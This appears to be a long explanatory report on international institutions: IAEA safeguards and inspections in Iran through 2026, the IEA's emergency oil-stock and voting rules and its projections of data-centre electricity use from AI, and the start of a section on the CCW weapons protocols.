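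Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's findings, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. It estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within a month.

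In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. But at the end of the month a mechanism in the 2015 deal brought back the UN sanctions, and Iran responded by no longer implementing the Cairo agreement, according to the Associated Press (2025).

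On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to adopt another resolution titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board told Iran to provide precise information on its nuclear material "without delay" and asked Grossi to report on the uranium stock before each quarterly meeting. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Its foreign minister blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency report from a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

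The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped the limited inspections it had resumed. When Grossi reported in June, inspectors had just visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had seen none of Iran's other declared facilities during the reporting period. The 2025 strikes had left 13 of the 22 declared facilities unaffected, so bomb damage cannot fully explain the loss of access.

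On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt a resolution with the same title as Grossi's report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). The Board demanded a complete inventory and the access needed to check it, but again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

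The delay briefly seemed to have worked. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and in late June Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But by September inspectors had not returned to any declared facility. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) defends the Board's repeated postponements as chances for Iran to change course.

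| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on the uranium stock | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded a full inventory and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The September resolution sent the Council the Board's findings and Grossi's latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The formal ground was still Iran's failure to cooperate over the uranium traces. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, reports that Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

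Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Russia and China also vetoed a US-backed panel of experts on the Iran sanctions (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Grossi appealed for immediate access at a Council meeting on 27 October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), but Iran did not open the bombed sites.

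In its November report, the agency said it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections. At the Board meeting that followed, he reported that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

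Iran argues that attacks and threats make normal inspections impossible. On 29 November its nuclear chief ruled out inspections under those conditions as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). But Grossi told the Board on the first day of the 2025 war that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law. The four Western powers that proposed the referral respond, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out.

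Iran might plausibly hide its uranium to protect it from further attack, since anyone who learned its location could bomb it. It would have the same reason to hide the uranium if it were planning a weapon. Without access, inspectors cannot tell whether Iran is planning one, and their inability to find the uranium is not evidence that Iran has built a bomb.

### What the agency can compel

A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a legal right to reports and access, but no power to force entry, seize uranium or fine a government. The agency can choose which declared facilities to inspect, request a special inspection elsewhere and put a refusal on record.

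In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected the country was hiding nuclear waste that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and accepted a freeze on its plutonium programme, but it expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Any party can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement then lapses too.

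Countries that export reactors and fuel generally sell only to states that accept safeguards, so a government that wants nuclear power also has good reason to comply with them. This incentive is weaker for a state already under heavy sanctions. Inspectors had their widest powers in Iraq after 1991, when the Security Council was united and Iraq had just lost a war.

### AI and data tools

The agency collects far more data than its staff can easily examine. If each of its 1,400 or so cameras took a picture every ten minutes, inspectors would have more than 70 million pictures a year to review, most of them showing an empty room or an undisturbed pond. The agency has tested machine-learning software that picks out the frames in which a fuel container moves, so inspectors can look at those first. Its analysts also search satellite images, trade data and scientific papers for signs of undeclared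 work, and software can help sort that material.

AI was on the agenda at the IAEA's safeguards symposium, held every four years, which about 1,000 people attended in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026. The February programme, *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026), listed machine learning and advanced analytics alongside robotics and new sensors. Another topic was how to oversee AI tools throughout their working life. The organisers also named AI and 3D printing as technologies that could undermine safeguards.

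Much of the symposium was about more ordinary ways to save inspectors' time. According to Xinhua, Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, pointed to work with companies and regulators on designing nuclear technologies with safeguards in mind. In World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*, an IAEA safeguards evaluator also calls cooperation with industry essential. A designer who leaves room for a camera or detector can save the operator an expensive alteration later.

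Image-sorting software has the same trade-off as the material balance. If staff set it to flag every possible movement, they get many false alarms, but if they make it less sensitive, it may miss a real movement. A person also has to check what it flags, because the Board could hardly accuse a government based on a score that nobody can explain.

Software cannot replace a measurement that inspectors have not been allowed to make. In early 2026, IAEA analysts used commercial satellite images to observe regular vehicle movement around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. They could not tell from the images whether the uranium was still inside. The agency asked Iran to let inspectors in to check, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were impracticable.

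## How does the IEA produce its advice, and what can it require of governments?

The IEA has no inspectors and little power over its members' energy policies. Its only hard requirements are that oil-importing members hold emergency reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and that all members share supplies in a severe shortage. Both rules are in the agency's founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022 version, published by Latvia's legal database, Likumi.lv).

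### The 90-day duty

Governments calculate the 90 days from the previous year's average daily net imports. A country whose net imports averaged 1 million barrels a day last year must have 90 million barrels in reserve this year. It can count oil in refinery tanks, terminals and tankers in port, but not military stocks or oil at sea. It must also subtract 10% for oil that would be inaccessible even in an emergency, so it needs 100 million barrels to be able to count 90 million. Oil stored abroad counts if the host government has promised not to hold it back.

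The IEA bases its oil reserve requirement on net imports, so net exporters such as Canada and Norway do not have to keep a reserve. Importing countries can choose who holds the oil. Some governments own it, and others require companies to hold more than they need for business.

A standing group of officials from member governments reviews each country's reserves. If a country falls short of the required 90 days, the Governing Board can adopt a recommendation by majority, but the treaty does not make recommendations binding. Australia dropped below 90 days in 2012 and stayed below for years without penalty. EU countries have a stronger reason to comply, because EU law contains a similar duty and the European Commission can take a government to court for breaching it.

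### The sharing system

After the 1973 embargo singled out the United States and the Netherlands, the treaty's drafters wanted to spread any future loss across the whole group. If members lose 7% of their normal supply, each must cut its consumption by 7%, and if they lose 12%, each must cut by 10%. Reserves fill the rest of the gap, and countries with more oil than the formula allows must pass some to countries with less.

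Suppose the members together use 40 million barrels a day and lose 4 million, or 10%. The 7% cut saves 2.8 million, and reserves have to supply the other 1.2 million. A member that normally uses 2 million barrels a day may now use 1.86 million. If it accounts for 5% of the group's required reserves, it must draw 60,000 barrels a day, 5% of the 1.2 million, from its own reserves. It then has a right to 1.8 million from its own wells and imports. If it can get only 1.5 million, the other members owe it 300,000 barrels a day.

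The process starts when the staff find that a large enough loss of oil supply has happened or is likely. A committee of senior officials checks the figures and reports to the Governing Board, which has to meet within two days. The emergency measures take effect unless the Board votes within another two days to stop or change them, and governments then have 15 days to carry them out. In most international bodies, governments that want action have to win a vote, but at the IEA a government has to win one to avoid sharing its oil.

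Members have never put this system fully into operation. Instead, they have agreed six times since 1991 to release stocks onto the market, where any buyer can bid for them. The treaty lets the Board take emergency measures not described in the treaty's text, as long as the decision is unanimous.

### The release of 2026

The sixth and largest release followed the outbreak of war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In 2025 about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, had passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA (2026) reported that by 11 March exports through the strait had fallen to less than a tenth of their pre-war level. Executive Director Fatih Birol called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March, and the next day all 32 agreed to make 400 million barrels available, equal to 20 days of normal traffic through the strait. In 2022,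 after Russia invaded Ukraine, members had released 183 million barrels, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

The agency proposed how much oil to release, but governments were already preparing to act. Japan said it would release oil whatever the others decided, according to Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026). In a statement quoted in Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), US Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the decision as the members agreeing to a request from President Trump.

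Each government then sent the agency its own plan. The pledges totaled 426 million barrels, according to a country-by-country list the IEA (2026) published later in March. The United States pledged 172.2 million, or 40%, and Japan 79.8 million. Canada and Mexico promised to pump more oil instead of drawing on stocks. Slovakia and Switzerland had joined the unanimous decision but are not on the list of contributors.

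Governments also decide how quickly to release their stocks, and they slowed down once the worst seemed over. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* reports that government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day in May, 1.5 million in June and 750,000 in July, partly because Japan and South Korea could again buy enough crude. More than 100 million of the promised barrels had not yet reached the market.

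A diesel shortage revived the effort in the autumn. Trump warned that he might ban US diesel exports unless other countries put more fuel on the market, and on 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). Five days later the IEA announced that finishing the March release quickly could supply about 100 million barrels. Analysts and some governments doubted that this was new oil.

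The Governing Board's decision of 15 October supports their doubts. By then, members had released about 330 million barrels, and the Board agreed to speed up the release of the remaining 100 million or so, including more than 20 million of diesel. Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, notes that members had already committed most of this oil and that the agency gave no timetable. The total would pass 400 million barrels because some countries were releasing more than they had first pledged.

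Members could have released more oil. In early October they still had around 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). World supply exceeded demand that month for the first time since the war began, but the agency expected diesel releases to continue for months, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

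### Who can outvote whom

Every member has three general votes, plus oil votes that originally reflected its share of the group's consumption. The 2022 text lists 30 countries with 190 votes in all. (Latvia joined later, and Norway takes part under a separate agreement.) The United States has 45 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 10, while the smallest oil users have three.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
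| Running the programme, adopting the budget, making recommendations | 60% of all votes, and half of the general votes cast |
| Stopping oil sharing after a loss to the whole group | 60% of all votes, and 23 of the 30 countries |
| Stopping oil sharing after a loss to one country | 27 of the 30 countries |
| New obligations, treaty amendments, emergency measures outside the treaty | Every country that votes |

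The United States cannot block an ordinary majority alone, because the other members have 145 votes and need only 114. But any member can stop a new obligation by voting against it. A member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, since abstentions do not count. The Board can also adopt a unanimous decision that exempts particular countries.

These rules make it much easier to assign the staff a new subject to study than to impose a new duty on governments. Anything that needs unanimity is hard to change, including the distribution of oil votes. South Korea has one oil vote, the same as Austria, although it uses far more oil.

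### From national data to energy scenarios

The agency's research depends on data that governments collect. Under the treaty, members must supply information on oil production, stocks, prices, consumption and transport, and must require oil companies to give them the necessary data. The agency's staff must keep the information confidential, and governments need not pass on details of individual sales or trade secrets.

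For other fuels, national statistical offices and ministries fill in yearly questionnaires on coal, gas, electricity and renewables, which the IEA shares with European and UN statisticians so that countries do not have to report the same data twice. IEA staff check that the totals are consistent and ask for a correction if, for example, a country reports burning much more gas than it produced, imported or took out of storage. Countries outside the agency do not have to answer, so their figures are often later and less detailed.

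The IEA publishes both forecasts and scenarios. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. The monthly *Oil Market Report*, for example, forecast in October that world oil demand would fall by 2.6 million barrels a day in 2026. A scenario works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, whether or not they are likely to come true. The agency's best-known publication, the yearly *World Energy Outlook*, is based on scenarios that mostly run to 2050.

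IEA staff produce a scenario by feeding assumptions about population, economic growth, technology costs and government policy into their energy model. The model first calculates demand for travel, home heating and materials such as steel. It then works out which technologies will meet that demand, given the prices and the rules. For example, it calculates how many drivers will buy electric cars. Other parts of the model calculate which power stations, refineries, oilfields and mines would supply the energy. If demand exceeds supply, the model raises the price and repeats the calculation until the two match.

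Much of the difference between scenarios comes from their policy assumptions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures that governments have already adopted. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that they have proposed or announced but not yet put into law. In the 2025 *Outlook*, world oil demand kept growing to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050 under current policies, but peaked around 2030 under stated policies. The Net Zero Emissions scenario works backward from an energy system with no net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 to the changes needed to reach it.

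These results can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, but readers can still ask whether the assumptions were reasonable. Ministries and investors often treat the Stated Policies Scenario as a forecast because they need one number to plan with. The 2026 edition, published on 19 November, still includes it, in the chapter *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026). *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'* (Delgado and Arasu, 2026) quotes Birol describing the edition's subject as a "range of energy futures". The edition has five of these futures, and fossil fuel demand falls only slightly in four of them, according to *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026).

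### Policy reviews and technology programmes

The agency also reviews its members' energy policies every few years. A team of IEA staff and officials from other member countries visits for about a week and interviews ministries, regulators, companies and outside experts. The team writes a report with recommendations, the government comments on the draft, and other members discuss it before publication. A separate series of reviews covers emergency preparedness. The government can reject the advice, as it can after an IAEA safety mission. But IEA members expect regular reviews, while the IAEA has to wait for a government to invite a safety mission.

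The treaty has an unusually flexible rule for joint work on technology, which lets any two or more members start a "special activity". Members that do not want to join take no part in the decision and cannot block it. They pay nothing towards the activity and have no obligations under it. About 40 technology collaboration programmes, on subjects from heat pumps to fusion, are based on this rule. The participants choose the research, share the costs and set their own voting rules. Companies and countries outside the IEA can also join.

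### From oil to minerals and AI

The treaty allows for work on subjects other than oil. Its chapter on long-term cooperation lists energy saving, solar power, hydrogen, fusion, nuclear safety and uranium enrichment. The Governing Board first used these provisions on a large scale in January 1976, when it unanimously adopted a long-term programme with an annex on energy research, reprinted by the American Society of International Law as *International Energy Agency* (1976). Members also agreed on a minimum price of $7 a barrel for imported oil, to protect companies investing in alternatives from a fall in the oil price.

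Later expansions mostly came from meetings of energy ministers. In 1983 ministers agreed to avoid relying too heavily on any one gas supplier, while Western Europe was buying more Soviet gas. In 1993 they adopted shared goals that included energy efficiency and environmental protection. In 2005 the G8 leaders, who had no formal authority over the agency, asked it for advice on a cleaner energy future, which led to a new series of technology studies. In 2015 ministers supported a wider idea of energy security that covered gas and electricity, and in 2022 they backed more work on reaching net zero and on critical minerals, such as the lithium and cobalt in batteries.

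The IEA began studying AI mainly because data centres use so much electricity. Its staff needed only time and money for this work, which the Board can provide in a budget adopted by majority, without a treaty amendment.

The IEA requires members to hold 90 days of oil, but it has no comparable requirement for any of these subjects. Members do not have to store gas or lithium under its rules, and its programme on the security of mineral supplies is voluntary. The agency's binding powers have changed little since 1974, although its research now covers the whole energy system.

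### The dispute over independence

The most controversial result of this expansion was *Net Zero by 2050*, which the agency published in May 2021 at the request of the British government, which was to host that year's UN climate summit. In the report's scenario, demand for oil and gas falls so fast that companies need no new fields beyond those already approved. Campaigners and some investors took this as advice to stop drilling. Saudi Arabia's energy minister compared the report to a sequel to the film *La La Land*, and OPEC later accused the agency of discouraging investment the world would need.

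In the United States, senior Republicans in Congress made a similar complaint in 2024, calling the agency a cheerleader for the energy transition. They objected in particular that it had dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020. Their point about method was reasonable, because without that scenario readers could not see how much of the projected fall in fossil fuel use depended on promises that governments might break. The net-zero report is harder to blame for low investment, because its result about new fields depends on demand falling first.

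In July 2025, Wright said that the United States would either reform the IEA or withdraw from it. That November, the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario. The timing makes it plausible that American pressure played a part, but the scenario had also become more useful because several governments were weakening their climate policies.

The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts and that it has not turned against oil and gas. Birol told an energy conference in Houston in March 2025 that the world needed investment in oil and gas production, "full stop". That September, the agency published a study finding that nearly 90% of such investment replaces output lost from ageing fields. Birol called energy security "the founding mandate of the IEA" when he announced the 2026 stock release.

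Wright was not satisfied, and said in New York on 23 September 2026, "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA", adding that he strongly preferred reform. *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), a Reuters dispatch published by Offshore Engineer, reports that he wanted the agency to focus on its core mission rather than "scenarios that are more politically popular". Yet three weeks later the Governing Board, on which the United States sits, agreed to speed up the oil release that Trump had asked for in March.

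The IEA is less protected from this kind of pressure than its reputation for neutral analysis might suggest. Its Executive Director and staff answer to bodies made up of member governments, and its treaty has no equivalent of the IAEA's ban on taking instructions from a government. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding and can leave without anyone's permission by giving twelve months' written notice to Belgium, which keeps the treaty's records. If it left, the other members would have to raise their contributions or cut the agency's work, and they would lose their claim on American oil under the sharing system. They could still arrange a joint oil release with the United States through the G7, as they did in October.

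## What has the IEA found about AI and electricity?

The IEA published its first major study of AI, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025. The study estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of world consumption. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) AI accounts for only part of this total, because data centres also house the servers for websites, email and video streaming. The agency projected that the total would more than double by 2030, to 945 TWh, and has since raised that projection only slightly.

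### How the agency makes its estimates

The IEA estimates data centres' electricity use from the equipment in them, because nobody collects meter readings from all the world's data centres. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of the 2025 study, the main input is the industry's projections of server shipments, which analysts weigh against limits on supply. From these they estimate how many servers are running, how much power each one draws and how heavily it is used, then add the electricity for storage, networks and cooling. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at the big technology companies' most efficient sites, but more than 30% at some older centres that businesses run for themselves.

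For a single site, the basic sum is:

electricity per year = power of the computing equipment × average load × overhead factor × 8,760 hours

The overhead factor is the site's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment, an average load of 80% and an overhead factor of 1.2 uses 100 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 8,760 = 840,960 megawatt-hours a year, or about 0.84 TWh. About 1,100 such sites would use the 945 TWh the IEA projected for 2030.

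| Assumption changed | Electricity per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 TWh |
| Average load of 50% | 0.53 TWh |
| Average load of 90% | 0.95 TWh |
| Overhead factor of 1.08 (cooling takes 7%) | 0.76 TWh |
| Overhead factor of 1.43 (cooling takes 30%) | 1.00 TWh |

A 10% change in any of these inputs changes the estimate by 10%, so the most important input is the one analysts know least about. For a new AI site, that is usually the load, because modern cooling is efficient and outsiders cannot see how busy the servers are. For the world as a whole, it is the amount of equipment companies will install.

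Announced capacities can also overstate electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its April 2026 update, developers often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first and then fill the building gradually. Multiplying the size of the connection by the hours in a year therefore gives too high a figure.

### Projections for 2030 and 2035

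The 2025 study included a central projection, the Base Case, and three alternatives.

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 | Share of world electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption and local bottlenecks | About 670 TWh | About 700 TWh | Under 2% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, better hardware and software | About 800 TWh | About 970 TWh | 2.6% |
| Base Case | Industry plans, limited by supply | 945 TWh | About 1,200 TWh | About 3% |
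| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems | About 1,260 TWh | Over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |

The highest figure for 2035 is about two and a half times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from how quickly companies build and use AI data centres, since the High Efficiency case cuts consumption by less than a fifth.

The agency had made a bolder forecast in January 2024 that data centres and cryptocurrencies together could use more than 1,000 TWh as early as 2026. That was near the top of a range that began at 620 TWh, but headlines used the higher figure. Data centres alone used 485 TWh in 2025.

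Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA had expected this, so in April 2026 it left its central projection for 2030 almost unchanged, at 950 TWh. The Stated Policies Scenario in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 has a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency has raised its estimate for 2030 by only about 6% in nineteen months, although spending on AI has risen far faster. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026.

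The projection depends on growth in AI's electricity use slowing. Electricity use at data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025, but the agency expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. Skai's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of the Guardian's coverage of the *Outlook*, gives the increase at AI data centres as 350 TWh a year by 2030. If that increase would triple their use, these centres used about 175 TWh in 2025. Five more years of 50% growth would take them to about 1,300 TWh, well above the agency's figure for all data centres.

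The IEA expects a slowdown because companies cannot get grid connections, gas turbines and advanced chips quickly enough. It expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. These limits make its more aggressive scenarios less likely before 2030. They may ease after that, and the agency thinks demand in the 2030s could be higher than it projected in 2025.

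### Other estimates

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is also based on equipment shipments but covers only the United States. It estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The IEA's figures imply about 185 TWh in 2024 and 425 TWh in 2030. If use grew by the same percentage each year between those dates, it would reach about 320 TWh in 2028, just below the laboratory's range.

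The two groups agree closely on recent consumption but disagree about future consumption. The laboratory's range mainly reflects different assumptions about how many AI chips companies will buy and how they will run and cool them. The IEA gives more weight to delays in connecting those chips to a power supply.

Pilz, Mahmood and Heim at RAND, an American research institute, made a much higher estimate in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025). They calculated that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity worldwide by 2030. Even at an average load of 60%, that would mean about 1,700 TWh a year for AI alone. They assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially and worked out the power needed to run them. The IEA estimates how much companies are likely to build given the obstacles, so its figure should be lower. If the obstacles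 turn out to be weaker than the IEA thinks, the RAND figure shows how far demand could overshoot the IEA's.

Adding up planned projects is less reliable. According to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, published by the IET, a British engineering institution, 140 proposed data centres in the UK could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. But the IEA's projection of 950 TWh a year is an average of only 108 GW for the whole world. It is more plausible that developers will never build most of the British projects than that the IEA is badly wrong, because a place in the queue for a grid connection costs much less than a data centre.

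The agency uses satellites to check which projects are actually being built. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a report on the *Outlook* by the Chinese financial site JRJ, says that the agency now monitors 93 large AI data centres and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years. It also says that fewer than 100 AI projects would need a total of 50 GW. At 80% load, they would use 350 TWh a year, as much as the increase that Skai reports for all AI data centres. The projection for 2030 may therefore depend heavily on whether companies finish a few dozen very large sites on time.

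### Grids, prices and emissions

In the IEA's Base Case, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, far less than factories, electric cars and air conditioners combined. But data centres are concentrated in a few places. The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centre consumption, and within a country new sites often cluster near existing ones.

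Another problem is that a company can build a data centre in two or three years, while power lines and power stations usually take longer. AI data centres are also difficult to supply because the servers' demand can swing by more than half of their rated power within a second when thousands of chips start or stop a task together. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA estimates that data centres could have 20–25 GW of them by 2030.

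Some American data-centre developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre demands, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden peaks. It expects on-site gas plants to provide about 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

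The effect of data centres on household bills depends on the local grid. If a region has spare power stations, a large, steady customer helps pay for them and can lower the price for everyone. If supply is already tight, the region must build more, and bills may rise. The greatest risk to other customers is that a utility builds for a data centre that never opens or uses much less power than its developer promised.

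The *Outlook* projects that carbon dioxide emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030. In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026), Kitson attributes the rise mainly to AI. Kommersant's *МЭА: выбросы CO2 от дата-центров к 2030 году вырастут на 70%* (2026) reports that by 2030 gas will supply 60% of the electricity for American data centres, coal about half for Chinese ones, and renewables 70% for those in the EU. In April the agency had projected that emissions would double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

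### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, three times the electricity that the IEA's Base Case projects data centres will use that year.

This comparison favours AI more than it should. The data centre figure is a projection of what companies will probably do, while the savings are what would be possible if energy users overcame barriers that the agency considers serious, such as a lack of digital skills and poor access to data. Much of the saving would also be in fuel, so it would not relieve a crowded electricity grid.

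Economic growth could also offset the savings. The IEA calculates that if AI makes economies more productive, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1–4% higher than otherwise. At the upper end of that range, the extra demand would cancel out the whole saving. The IEA adds that energy policies and technologies will affect demand much more than this extra growth will.

Efficiency gains within AI have a similarly uncertain effect. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every web search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centre consumption. But making a video or running an agent that works through many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and people are using these services more.

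### What the agency recommends

The IEA's advice in April 2026 was mostly about how governments and grid operators should deal with data centres. It recommended reforming the queues for grid connections, speeding up permits and designing tariffs that share the cost of new lines and power stations fairly. It also recommended that operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to draw less from the grid when power is short. A data centre with batteries or its own generators could do this without switching off its servers.

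The agency also urged governments to help energy companies adopt AI by opening up data and training staff. According to an IEA document, a planned report on connecting data centres is meant to give governments a "toolkit" of solutions.

### Public facts about a private industry

Without the IEA's figures, a regulator deciding whether to approve a new power line would depend heavily on forecasts from the companies that want it. The IEA gives governments an independent figure to compare with those forecasts, and it publishes its method and range of uncertainty. It also runs an online Energy and AI Observatory. In a description quoted on the web page *How much electricity will AI need?*, the agency says the observatory provides "up-to-date data and analysis" on AI's energy use and its applications in the energy industry.

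The agency lacks company data that would make its figures much more reliable. Its members are required to collect data from oil companies but not from AI companies. The 2025 study reports substantial uncertainty even about how much electricity data centres use today. China, which accounts for a third of the projected growth, is not required to supply any data.

Companies publish some figures themselves, but they choose what to count. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. The figure excluded the energy for training the model, and Google did not say how many prompts it handled, so outsiders could not calculate the total. EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database, but the public sees only combined figures.

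The IEA has asked the technology industry for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures." At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged major AI companies to disclose the full environmental footprint of their systems and to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). A full footprint is broader than energy consumption and would presumably include water and chip manufacturing. Guterres cannot compel companies to publish it. The IEA's projections for American gas and Chinese coal suggest that the industry will miss his 2030 target by a wide margin.

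Better disclosure would help governments plan power supplies, but they would learn little from it about the dangers of AI models. Two sites that use the same amount of electricity might be running very different work, such as training a new model or generating videos for millions of users. AI also needs less energy for the same task each year, so a fixed amount of electricity supports increasingly capable systems. Inspectors might use power consumption to look for a hidden data centre, but they would need other evidence to learn what its models could do. The IEA studies how AI could help attackers disrupt energy systems, but it does not test models for dangerous abilities or judge whether they are safe to release.

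## How does the CCW turn expert discussion into rules on weapons?

Unlike the IEA, the CCW has almost no capacity for research, but its parties can write binding rules on particular weapons. They began in 1980 with three protocols, and have since added two more and rewritten the one on mines. Twice, some governments wanted stronger rules than the CCW's parties could agree on, so they negotiated a separate treaty elsewhere.

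### A short treaty with five protocols

The main treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), has only eleven articles, which mostly cover how states join, leave and add protocols. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can accept others later. The United States, for example, joined in 1995 with the protocols on undetectable fragments and mines, and accepted those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers in 2009.

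In July 2023 the treaty had 126 parties, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and each protocol had fewer.

| Protocol | Adopted | What it does | Parties in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 119 |
| II, as amended | 1996 | Restricts mines, booby traps and improvised bombs | 106 |
| III | 1980 | Bans attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons | 115 |
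| IV | 1995 | Bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | 109 |
| V | 2003 | Requires measures to clear unexploded munitions and protect civilians from them | 97 |

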